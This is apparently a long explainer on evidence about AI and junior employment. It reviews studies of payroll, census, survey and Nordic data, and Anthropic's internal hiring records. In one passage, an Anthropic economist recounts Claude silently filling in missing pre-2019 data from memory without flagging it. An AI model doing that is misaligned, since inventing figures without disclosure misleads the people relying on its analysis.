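The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make employers more cautious, so critics asked whether rates explain the fall in young workers' employment better than AI does. Remote work is another possible explanation, because beginners learn less when their colleagues are at home.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that are similar in each respect. They used firms with records going back to 2018 to also see what happened before the pandemic. The results show how much less young people's employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

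| What the comparison adjusts for | Difference in growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Whether the work can be done from home | −17.3 points |
| Share of job adverts offering remote or hybrid work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| Interest rates, remote-work adverts and degrees together | −8.0 points |

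Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) explain in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February note, that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. Rates have also peaked and fallen, while the gap has kept growing.

The test's sensitivity measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly captures effects on the production of goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rises affected software companies. It also treats workers of all ages alike.

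In their February note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the within-firm decline for exposed young workers becomes significant only in 2024. They conclude that factors other than AI probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. The later timing fits the AI explanation better than a fall beginning the month after ChatGPT appeared, because few employers could have reorganised their recruitment so quickly. But the raw 19% figure is measured from November 2022, so it probably includes some decline that AI did not cause.

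Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because the economists Lambert and Schindler found that it accounts for much of the apparent AI effect in data from online profiles and job adverts. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the ADP records, allowing for remote work made the effect larger. By 2025, each step up in AI exposure went with a junior share of hiring about 1.5 percentage points lower than in 2019 after allowing for remote work, compared with 1.1 points lower without that adjustment. The results may differ partly because the ADP analysis defines junior workers by age, while Lambert and Schindler define them by role.

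### Education halves the estimate

Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the difference from 17.9 points to 9.1, which is only borderline significant. Adjusting for interest rates and remote-work adverts as well reduces it to 8.0 points, which is not significant. The margin of error for the 8.0-point estimate runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3, so the data are compatible with both the full 17.9-point effect and no effect.

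In the panel of firms that goes back only to 2021, adjusting for education alone reduces the difference from 19.3 points to 5.9 points, which is also not statistically significant.

How to read this depends on why education matters. Perhaps schools and universities taught students less during the pandemic, and employers now find recent graduates less prepared. Education would then be a rival explanation to AI, and the economists should adjust for it. But AI may be best at the codified knowledge that degrees teach. In that case, a high share of graduates is part of what makes an occupation vulnerable to AI, and adjusting for education removes some of the effect the economists are trying to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat 18 and 9 points as the ends of a plausible range.

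It is hard to separate the effects of AI exposure from problems specific to graduates, because exposed occupations tend to employ many graduates. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has a workforce that is more than 35% graduates. Where over 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment has generally fallen, with only small differences by exposure. Where under 30% have degrees, it has fallen in exposed occupations and grown in the least exposed ones. Poor preparation among graduates can't easily explain that split in occupations that employ few of them. But the general decline in graduate occupations suggests that young graduates are having trouble well beyond the jobs that AI does best.

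### The gap before ChatGPT

Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations was already diverging before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, office workers kept their jobs more easily than cleaners and factory staff did. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, compared with 2018 and 2019. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, and young people's relative employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen about 17 more points since.

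Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if this were only the end of a pandemic boom, the fall should have stopped at the old level, but it continued for more than three years. This is a good argument against a simple return to normal, but it doesn't show that anything new began in late 2022. Exposed occupations lost 13 points in about two and a half years before ChatGPT and 17 points in just over three and a half years after it, an average of roughly 5 points a year in both periods.

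A slow change that began around 2020 could produce the same figures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues name disrupted education and remote work as possible causes alongside AI. In the November 2025 version, they wrote that exposure had not meaningfully predicted young people's employment before language models spread. But in the 2026 revision, they devote a section to the earlier divergence and write that the patterns "cannot be read as causal effects of AI".

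### A smaller gap in national surveys

The American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, shows a much smaller gap than the ADP records do. Its latest data are for 2024, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared growth from 2022 to 2024 in both sources. They limited the survey to full-time employees to match the ADP panel. The figures compare the most exposed fifth with the least exposed among workers aged 22 to 25.

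| Sector | ADP | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 points | −4.9 points |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 points | −1.5 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |
| Manufacturing, construction and other goods | −3.7 points | +5.7 points |
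| All sectors | −13.2 points | −1.9 points |

The national figure of −1.9 points is not statistically different from zero. Part of its disagreement with the ADP figure may come from the survey, because the Census Bureau changed how it weights responses in 2024 and advised against comparing totals across years. Without the weights, the national gap is −4.2 points, still less than a third of the ADP figure. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used more recent national data and also found no jump in graduate unemployment in summer 2026.

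The two sources agree closely about professional services, information and finance, the sector that includes most technology and research companies. The ADP pattern is probably a fair description of the job market for aspiring programmers and analysts up to 2024. The 19% figure does not apply to all young Americans in exposed jobs, because hospitals, schools and government offices seem to have hired many of the people that other employers did not.

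Young people may also have found work at firms outside the panel, which excludes every company founded since January 2021 and includes very few firms with fewer than ten employees. Start-ups could have created some of the missing junior jobs, although the economists cite evidence that new AI companies tend to hire fewer people, and more senior ones. These limits also make the panel unrepresentative of AI safety organisations, many of which are very small.

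## Other labour-market data: where they agree and disagree

Economists have checked whether the 19% gap in the ADP records also appears in other data. Most who count young or junior workers separately also find a decline in exposed jobs, usually of 5% to 14%. Most who look at the whole workforce find no clear effect, but both findings can be right because young people are a small part of the workforce. The cause is harder to establish, because some of the decline seems to have begun before ChatGPT came out.

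### Firms that adopt AI

An exposure score shows what AI could do in an occupation, but employers may never use AI for that work. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, therefore looked for firms that were adopting generative AI. They combined LinkedIn profiles with job adverts from 281,111 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least once for someone to build generative AI into its operations, and 10,433 firms had done so by March 2025.

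In the latest version, from May 2026, junior employment at adopters moved in line with that at other firms from 2015 to 2022, then fell by about 9% relative to them within six quarters. Senior employment has grown faster at adopters since 2015. Most of the junior decline came from reduced hiring, while juniors already at these firms became less likely to leave, much as in the ADP data. The decline was larger for juniors from mid-ranking universities than for those from the most or least prestigious ones.

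Hosseini and Lichtinger define "junior" broadly. Their data comes from Revelio Labs, which sorts jobs into seven levels using titles, work histories and ages, and they count the bottom two as junior. Those two levels cover 55% of employees at the average firm, so they must include many people with more than two years' experience.

Adopters employ about 16% of the people in the sample, so even if AI caused the whole 9% fall, it would have removed only a little over 1% of the sample's junior jobs. A fall that small would be hard to see in figures for the whole economy. Some firms' staff use AI even though the firm has never advertised for an AI specialist. Hosseini and Lichtinger count those firms as non-adopters, which probably makes their estimate too small.

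The main weakness is that adopters are unusual firms. They average 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms, and about half are in information or professional services, so the end of the pandemic technology boom could have hit them harder. Hosseini and Lichtinger got similar results when they compared firms within the same industry, and they found no sign that juniors at adopters were more sensitive to interest rates.

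Junior employment across the 10,433 adopters began falling in early 2023, before most of them had advertised for an AI specialist. Only about 30 firms a month became adopters before 2023, so perhaps 500 had adopted by the end of 2022. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped filling posts they expected to automate soon, but cannot test this directly. They add that the decline could prove temporary if those firms expected too much of AI.

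They also measured the change from the date of each firm's own first advert, which deals with part of the problem. Junior employment started falling about two quarters after the advert and was 8% lower after eight quarters. But the data end in March 2025, so only firms that adopted by early 2023 had eight quarters of follow-up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list further difficulties with studies of this type: firms choose whether to adopt, researchers measure adoption poorly, and one firm's adoption can affect hiring at its competitors.

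Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, has studied both firms and occupations in Britain, as he explained in an interview, *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026). *Generative AI* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, reports that highly exposed firms cut employment by 4.5%, almost entirely in junior roles. PoliticsHome gives the same total and puts the fall in junior positions at 5.8%. Both figures can be right only if juniors make up roughly three-quarters of these firms' staff, so this definition of junior is probably broad too.

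Exposed British firms also became about 16 percentage points less likely to post new vacancies. Adverts fell most for technical roles such as software engineering and data analysis, which would-be alignment researchers often apply for, while adverts for sales representatives rose slightly. The study measures exposure by what a firm's staff do, so it does not show that the firms with the largest falls were using AI.

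### Job adverts

Job adverts show the steepest declines. In New York City, entry-level postings in computer and mathematical occupations have fallen by 49% since 2022, according to a September 2026 report by the nonprofit Center for an Urban Future. *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that entry-level hiring was also much lower in office support, finance, the arts and education.

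An earlier report from the same group covered all entry-level jobs in the city. Bloomberg's *For young New York job hunters, entry-level roles are vanishing* puts the decline at 37% between 2022 and 2024, or nearly 30,000 positions. Paid internships fell from nearly 11,000 in 2019 to just under 7,000 in 2024.

The 49% and 37% figures both start in 2022, when technology companies were still hiring unusually fast. If entry-level adverts that year were 50% above normal, a 49% fall would leave them about 24% below normal, which is still a serious decline but about half the reported one. The internship figures avoid this problem because they start in 2019, and they also show a large drop.

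A general hiring freeze is a poor explanation for the drop in entry-level hiring in New York. The NYC Comptroller's *What Is Going on with NYC Jobs?* puts the state's hiring rate at 3.7% in December 2025, above both pre-pandemic levels and the national rate of 3.3%. This is one month's figure for the whole state, but it suggests that employers there were still recruiting, though less often at entry level.

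The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US looked at the entry-level share of job adverts in a November 2026 report. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that in the year to June 2026 this share was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021 in industries with widespread AI use, but virtually unchanged in the economy as a whole. If the share were normally 20%, a fall of this size would leave it between 18.4% and 19.4%. The number of entry-level adverts could have fallen much further if employers were also advertising fewer senior jobs.

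Researchers disagree about whether job adverts for senior workers have fallen too. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a 2025 analysis by Simon, which found that entry-level adverts had fallen by more than 35% since January 2023. A 10-point increase in an occupation's AI exposure was associated with an 11% fall in demand for entry-level workers and a 7% rise in demand for senior workers. But Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, found in 2026 that adverts in exposed occupations had fallen just as sharply for senior workers as for junior ones. According to The Economist, they also found that the decline had begun before ChatGPT.

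The Google result may be compatible with the evidence that senior employment has held up, because firms get many of their senior staff by promoting juniors. The invented firm below normally stays the same size, then halves both its junior and senior hiring.

| | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start of the year | 100 | 100 |
| New hires in a normal year | +20 | +4 |
| Promotions | −10 | +10 |
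| Departures | −10 | −14 |
| Staff at the end of a normal year | 100 | 100 |
| Staff at the end if hiring halves | 90 | 98 |

The same cut in recruitment at both levels reduces junior employment by 10% but senior employment by only 2%. Part of the junior decline in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data could therefore come from AI-adopting firms cutting recruitment at all levels. This would not explain their finding that junior employment at these firms fell about 7% more in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones.

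Adverts are also an imperfect guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that generative AI leads employers to post more vacancies they are less serious about filling. If that is common, the number of adverts could stay level while hiring falls.

The content of junior jobs is changing as well. In a sample of adverts from about 1,000 firms, Hosseini and Lichtinger compared how often tasks appeared before and after ChatGPT. At firms that adopted AI, the tasks most exposed to it became rarer in junior adverts relative to the least exposed tasks, by 15 to 17 percentage points more than at other firms. This result is only marginally significant, and they found no such shift in senior adverts. Juniors also did not clearly take over senior tasks, which an optimist might expect them to do if AI makes beginners more capable.

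*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) distinguishes two ways job adverts can become less exposed to AI. Employers can advertise fewer exposed jobs, or keep advertising a job but change its tasks. Employers are doing both with junior jobs, often together. An occupation's exposure score does not reflect the second change, so a junior programmer who now mostly checks AI output still counts as highly exposed.

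### Government records

The US government has employment records that cover far more employers than any payroll company's. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses them to follow workers aged 22 to 24 in each combination of industry and state. In the fifth of these groups most exposed to AI, young people's employment fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT came out, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Reduced hiring was the main cause, and the link between exposure and weaker youth employment appeared in most sectors of the economy.

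This is probably the best independent support for the ADP result, because it does not depend on who buys ADP's services or has a LinkedIn profile. Its main weakness is that the records don't list occupations, as Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. So a receptionist and a programmer at the same software company get the same exposure score.

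Tucker found that the hiring rate in exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025. The rate measures hires as a share of existing jobs, and it recovered because there were fewer existing jobs. The recovery therefore does not show that graduates' prospects improved. Suppose an industry has 100 young workers, 40% of whom leave each year, and it hires 40 a year. If it permanently cuts hiring to 32, its young workforce shrinks towards 80. The hiring rate then returns to 40%, because 32 is 40% of 80, but there are still a fifth fewer openings than before.

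The drop in hiring was immediate, which again seems too fast for automation to be the cause. Tucker also finds some evidence of earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic, and discusses remote work and rising education levels as possible reasons. Changes in interest rates might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment, but not the sudden drop in hiring.

Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, gave each college major an exposure score based on the jobs its recent graduates used to take, so the score does not depend on where graduates ended up after ChatGPT. In the paper's September version, employment soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for the most exposed graduates. Part of the earnings drop came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors, including retail and food service, as Gioino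 (2026) describes in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors*.

The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found no sign of young graduates working in occupations outside their field (*How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI*). The two findings can both be true because a sector is different from an occupation. A graduate who writes software for a supermarket chain, for example, works in retail but is still a programmer. Still, Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, concludes that the research on majors strengthens the case that AI is responsible but doesn't rule out the technology industry's hiring correction as an explanation.

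### Surveys of households

The Budget Lab at Yale has produced the best-known evidence that AI has not disrupted the job market. Martha Gimbel and colleagues measured how quickly the mix of occupations in the US workforce was changing and found broad stability 33 months after ChatGPT's release, as they explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but this began before generative AI was widespread, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). In its analysis of 14 October 2026, the lab still found no clear sign that AI was affecting employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

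The Yale work is good evidence against mass job losses, but it could easily miss a problem confined to beginners. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation, an 11% fall in their employment lowers the occupation's total by 0.9%. A small rise among older workers would offset that fall.

Results from household surveys also depend on how researchers score exposure. Eckhardt and Goldschlag compared unemployment in more and less exposed occupations using five different measures. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's summary, only two of the five gave statistically significant differences, and those were small. Crane and Soto studied computer programmers and found employment growth about 3 percentage points lower after ChatGPT's release than before, even allowing for changes in the industries that employ programmers.

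In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) looked at young people starting jobs, which is closer to the question of entry-level hiring. They estimated that entry by people aged 22 to 25 into occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen by 14% relative to unexposed occupations. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in exposed occupations.

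The widely quoted 14% figure is weak evidence by itself. Massenkoff and McCrory describe it as barely statistically significant. They also point out that some young people may have stayed in their existing jobs or moved to other kinds of work, and that surveys record job changes imperfectly. TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected the chart of job starts three days after publication because the labels for the most exposed and unexposed groups were swapped.

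Unemployment figures can miss slower hiring, and the San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* suggests that this has happened. Employment in AI-exposed occupations has fallen only for younger workers, mainly because fewer people are entering these jobs directly from outside the workforce, such as students starting work straight after university. Layoffs and slower job-finding among the unemployed contributed little.

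The most recent test, by Fairlie and Wu, is also one of the most reassuring. They counted graduates aged 22 to 25 who wanted a job but were not actively looking, as well as those officially unemployed. The unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher on this broader measure, but it still showed no significant increase in summer 2026. Young graduates also did not do significantly worse relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees.

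Fairlie and Wu thought 2026 might be the first year in which AI use was widespread enough to affect graduates, so the lack of a jump is informative. However, they compared 2026 with the previous four years. If graduates' prospects had already worsened by 2023 or 2024, as other studies suggest, their baseline includes part of that decline. They also count a graduate who settles for work in a shop as employed.

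### Denmark and Sweden

Humlum and Vestergaard's study of Denmark is the strongest evidence that AI has had little effect. They surveyed large numbers of workers about their use of generative AI and matched the answers to their job records, so they did not have to infer who used AI from occupations or job adverts. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger's summary, workers had taken up the tools quickly, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours.

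This result seriously weakens the claim that AI is already reducing the work available to people in exposed jobs. It conflicts less with the evidence on hiring. If a firm recruits eight graduates instead of ten, those eight can have the same pay and hours as before, and the two who missed out will not show up in the earnings of people with jobs.

Lodefalk and colleagues (2026) used Swedish employment registers and job adverts to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same employers. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations fell by about 5.5% in relative terms after ChatGPT's release, while employment of those over 50 rose slightly. Sweden and Denmark have fairly similar labour markets, so national differences are unlikely to explain the whole disagreement with the Danish finding. The choice of measure seems to matter, since Lodefalk and colleagues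 counted young people in jobs, while the Danish finding concerns the pay and hours of people who use AI.

### The end of the hiring boom

After the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, many technology companies had more staff than they needed and few employees were leaving, so they would have had little reason to hire graduates even if AI had not improved.

Total employment in technology has fallen by only 0.7% since 2023, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026). Total employment can stay steady, however, even when an industry hires very few beginners. The report also notes that only about one in ten young graduates works in technology. It concludes that the industry's troubles are too small to explain the weak market for graduates as a whole, and suggests that low hiring across the economy may be the main cause.

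The US now has what economists call a "low hire, low fire" market, in which employers take on few people and dismiss few. Beginners suffer most because they have no job to keep. Suppose a group of employers has 1,000 staff in total and replaces the 4% who leave each month. If fewer people quit, for reasons unrelated to AI, and the share leaving falls to 3.3%, total employment stays at 1,000 but monthly openings drop from 40 to 33. A graduate looking for a first job then has 17.5% fewer openings to apply for.

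A shortage of openings should affect beginners in every kind of job, though, so it does not explain why young people's employment in ADP's records grew in less exposed occupations while it shrank in exposed ones. Tucker also found that when ChatGPT came out, employers in exposed industries abruptly hired fewer young people to replace leavers, compared with older workers in the same industries. Low hiring probably explains much of graduates' general difficulty but less of the difference between occupations.

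British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* cites figures showing that entry-level hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia are 14% to 29% lower than in 2019, while senior hires are 5% to 21% higher. This counts against a simple return to normal after the boom, which should have brought entry-level hiring back to about its 2019 level. The think tank sees remote work, which spread in all four countries during the pandemic, as a possible cause.

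Frank and colleagues make the best case that something other than AI started the decline. According to The Economist, they found that conditions for workers in exposed jobs had deteriorated before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report some earlier divergence, as does Tucker. AI could still have contributed later, since it was far more capable by 2025 than in 2022.

Economists at two regional US Federal Reserve banks differ on how AI is affecting young workers. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes most of their recent difficulty to the business cycle, and a meaningful share to rising demand for AI skills. On this account, AI hurts beginners partly because employers now ask for skills that few beginners have. The Dallas Fed's *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith, 2026) instead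 points to lower demand for people whose tasks AI can do more efficiently. Training would help newcomers much more if they lack skills that employers want than if employers need fewer people.

### Why the results differ

The table sets out the main studies. Employment percentages are relative to less exposed workers or firms, except Klein Teeselink's, which are average falls at exposed firms.

| Study | Who it covers | Result | Main weakness |
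|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Junior staff at US firms | 9% lower at firms that adopt AI | Adopters are unusual firms, and the fall began before most had adopted |
| Klein Teeselink | Junior staff at UK firms | 5.8% lower at exposed firms | Measures exposure, not use of AI |
| Tucker | US workers aged 22 to 24 | 12% lower in exposed industries | No data on occupations |
| Lodefalk and colleagues | Swedish workers aged 22 to 25 | 5.5% lower in exposed occupations | Compares jobs only within the same employer |
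| Massenkoff and McCrory | US job starters aged 22 to 25 | 14% less entry into exposed occupations | Barely significant |
| Iscenko and Curto Millet | Job adverts | Equal falls for juniors and seniors | Adverts are not hires |
| Gimbel and colleagues | All US workers | No clear link with AI | Could miss a fall limited to the young |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers | No effect on earnings or hours | People who were never hired have no earnings to measure |
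| Fairlie and Wu | US graduates aged 22 to 25 | No jump in unemployment in summer 2026 | The earlier years may already include a decline |

Findings differ most between studies of all workers and studies of beginners. Country matters less than it first appears, because studies find declines among young or junior workers in the United States, Britain and Sweden. Whether a study measures job adverts or employment matters a good deal, since the same fall in adverts can lead to different falls in employment. Studies of AI adoption come closer to showing that AI caused the declines than studies of exposure to AI, but firms that adopt AI differ from others in ways that are hard to adjust for.

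These data support three findings well. AI has not caused widespread job losses. Employment of young or junior workers in exposed jobs has fallen relative to that of other workers since late 2022. Most of that decline came from employers hiring fewer people, with little sign of extra dismissals. How much AI contributed is still uncertain. It is also uncertain whether employers have shifted from hiring junior workers to hiring senior ones, because studies of job adverts have produced conflicting results.

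Much of this evidence also comes from before many programmers were delegating long tasks to coding agents. Hosseini and Lichtinger's employment data stop in March 2025, and Tucker's main estimate stops in mid-2025. Graduates applying for technical jobs in late 2026 may face a larger effect than either study measured, although Fairlie and Wu's summer figures show no sign of a sudden effect.

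## How frontier labs hire: statements, staff profiles and vacancies

Frontier labs build AI agents and were among the first companies to rely on them, so they should notice early if agents reduce the need for junior engineers. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. The company grew so fast over that period that it probably employs more junior technical staff than before. Far less is public about OpenAI and Google DeepMind, or about any lab's safety teams.

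### What lab leaders say about their own companies

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he could already feel junior hiring slowing at his company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he could foresee Anthropic needing fewer junior people and, later, fewer intermediate-level people.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the magazine Reason that the company was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". The Decoder's headline for its article on the remark, *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, goes well beyond what he said. Clark did not say in the remark that Anthropic had stopped hiring juniors.

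Clark was blunter with the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein. According to a study guide to the Ezra Klein Show episode *How Fast Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?*, he said that senior people with good intuitions and taste were becoming more valuable, and called the value of junior people "more dubious".

In June 2026, Clark described a "barbell" pattern in Anthropic's hiring on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast (transcript: *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, The Transcript Desk). He said the company was hiring more senior people than in the past, and that its early-career hires often knew AI tools very well. He also said some teams were hiring slightly fewer young people than before.

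Clark's most concrete example is a new team on AI and the rule of law. He had planned to hire engineers and then legal scholars, but he hired only the scholars because Claude could do much of the engineering for them. AI reduced the team's demand for senior and junior engineers alike, so the example has little to do with seniority.

On the same podcast, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, said the company had changed its tests for economists. Candidates used to download data and analyze it live. Anthropic now looks more at whether they can direct a model and judge what it produces. McCrory once asked Claude for a comparison that needed data from before 2019. Claude couldn't get the data, so it filled in figures from memory without flagging this. A new graduate might catch that, but someone who has used the data for years is more likely to notice that a number looks wrong.

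The forecasts are far more dramatic than these accounts of present hiring. Amodei has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within a couple of years. Clark expects that AI could bring very fast economic growth together with unemployment normally seen only in recessions. But Fortune (2026) reported in July that McCrory had reviewed 18 months of the company's economic research and found no significant effect on the US labour market so far. Unemployment was 4.2% in June. These figures don't rule out the forecasts, which are about the next few years, but the forecasts aren't evidence about whom the labs are hiring now.

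An executive who says Claude can do a junior engineer's work is also advertising Claude, so personnel records deserve more weight than such statements, even though the statements may be true.

### Anthropic's records of its junior staff

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) used the company's internal data to study how AI agents had changed its workforce. Its four authors include McCrory and Massenkoff, who also estimated that young Americans' entry into highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14%.

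Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the full report's main figures. Since early 2025, juniors have fallen from 21% to 14% of Anthropic's technical staff, and from 27% to 9% of its technical hires. Adverts for junior posts have dropped especially sharply since December 2025.

These are shares of a total that was growing very quickly. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, while technical staff slipped from 61% to 56% of the company. For a company that starts with 500 people, the same changes would look like this:

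| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 500 | 1,500 |
| Technical staff | 305 | 840 |
| Junior technical staff | 64 | 118 |

The junior share falls by a third, but the number of junior technical staff rises by 84%. The true increase could be larger or smaller, because the junior shares go back to early 2025 and the tripling covers only the past year. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* puts the company's growth at 146% in a year, less than a tripling. Even at that rate, Anthropic would have about 50% more junior technical staff.

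However, Anthropic probably hires fewer juniors each month than it used to. The junior share of its hires fell from 27% to 9%, so it would need to make three times as many technical hires to take on the same number of juniors. Technical hiring has increased, but probably by less than that. Machine Heart's *Anthropic's Hiring Secret*, which describes an analysis of LinkedIn profiles, reports that 686 of the company's engineers joined in 2025 and another 455 in 2026 up to June. That is about 57 a month in 2025 and between 76 and 91 a month in 2026, depending on when in June the count ended.

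If the 27% and 9% shares applied to those engineers, junior hires would have dropped from about 15 a month to 7 or 8. This estimate probably overstates the fall, because the 27% dates from early 2025, when Anthropic was smaller and likely hiring fewer than 57 engineers a month.

There is therefore strong evidence that juniors make up a smaller share of Anthropic's hires than they used to, and reasonable evidence that the company hires fewer of them per month. It probably does not employ fewer juniors in total.

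The figures also fit poorly with Clark's barbell. A barbell pattern would mean hiring many people at both ends of the experience range, but the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires has fallen by two-thirds. Engineering and research teams had already given junior posts lower priority by April, two months before Clark said some teams were hiring slightly fewer young people.

### How much of Anthropic's decline is due to AI

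Wilmers and colleagues attribute the decline to AI, and some of their evidence is quite direct. In January 2026, staff in core technical teams began talking about lower demand for juniors. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. The result as quoted covers hiring in general, though, so some of those managers may have cut back on experienced people too.

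According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a detailed Chinese summary of the study, teams that used Claude heavily found they could hand it more and more routine coding and debugging. The effect was especially clear for performance engineers, who make software run faster. One interviewee said the team's hiring needs had changed almost overnight.

The same summary reports that the number of junior staff at Anthropic grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude for more complex work. This comparison is useful because Anthropic's rapid growth and access to money affected every role. But roles with complex uses of Claude probably involve complex work anyway, and a company under pressure to expand might want experienced staff for them even without Claude.

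Wilmers and colleagues measure the decline from early 2025, but staff only began discussing lower demand for juniors in January 2026. If much of the decline came before then, it probably had other causes as well. One may be rapid growth, because a company gaining customers quickly needs people who have already run very large computer systems, and few beginners have.

Anthropic has increased its technical hiring even though its engineers now submit code at five times the rate of six months earlier. This is consistent with the argument that cheaper work creates jobs, but most of the new jobs went to people above junior level.

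Wilmers and colleagues examined whether the agents were responsible for the extra code. They compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not yet adopted them, allowing for differences between individuals and between months. Output rose quickly after adoption. Agent-written code was about as likely to survive for 90 days as code that the same employee wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. The researchers acknowledge that engineers chose when to adopt the tools. Eager adopters may therefore have been about to speed up anyway, and more code does not always mean more useful work.

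By August, agents working under employees' direction ran six hours for every hour staff worked. The calculation assumes a 40-hour week and excludes pauses longer than half an hour. Agents nevertheless spent about 80% of these sessions waiting for someone to give instructions or approve a step. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now what limits the agents' output.

Anthropic's managers seem to have decided that this is not a reason to hire more juniors, even though each one would be another person to check agents' work. Perhaps this is because juniors need attention from senior staff before they can be trusted to supervise agents alone. The study does not test this explanation directly, and managers could decide differently if new recruits learned to check agents' work more quickly.

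The researchers used software to classify interviewers' scorecards for several thousand employees since 2024. Comments on the use of AI tools rose from about 5% to 15% of assessments for technical jobs, and from about 7% to 28% for other jobs. For technical jobs, interviewers paid more attention to autonomy and judgement and relatively less to specialist knowledge.

Autonomy and judgement often come with experience, but they are not the same as years in a job. A 23-year-old who has run a serious independent project might score better on them than a specialist with ten years in one narrow area. The scorecards cover only people Anthropic hired, so they don't show how many such 23-year-olds it turned away.

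Outside researchers have questioned the motives behind the study and its framing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays their comments from the Guardian, which noted that Anthropic could list on the stock market as soon as November. A company that may soon sell shares has an obvious interest in showing that its product makes staff more productive. This casts more doubt on Anthropic's explanation than on its numbers, because it can count junior hires from its own records but had to judge why there are fewer of them, and it sells the product supposed to be the cause.

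### What the LinkedIn profiles add

Anthropic's study does not show how experienced its "junior" staff are. The LinkedIn analysis helps because it measures experience in years. BestHub identifies the analyst as Seb, the talent lead at the recruitment company Fonzi AI. Seb collected 5,306 profiles that listed Anthropic as the current employer and kept the 1,680 that belonged to engineers.

The median engineer had 12.2 years of prior experience, and the middle half had between 8.8 and 16.5 years. About 44% had 13 years or more, and 50 people (3%) had less than three. About two-thirds had joined since the start of 2025, so these figures mostly reflect recent hiring.

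There is no earlier count to compare Anthropic's 3% with, and it isn't obvious what a normal figure would be. If engineers worked for 40 years and their ages were evenly spread, 7.5% of them would have under three years' experience. Any company that recruits mainly from its rivals would fall below that. Anthropic's 3% is low, but it is less far from 7.5% than its closeness to zero might suggest.

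The LinkedIn figures and Anthropic's own give rather different pictures:

| Group at Anthropic in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Engineers with under three years' experience (LinkedIn) | 3% |
| Engineers with under six years' experience (LinkedIn) | 10% |
| Technical hires at junior level (Wilmers and colleagues) | 9% |
| Technical staff at junior level (Wilmers and colleagues) | 14% |

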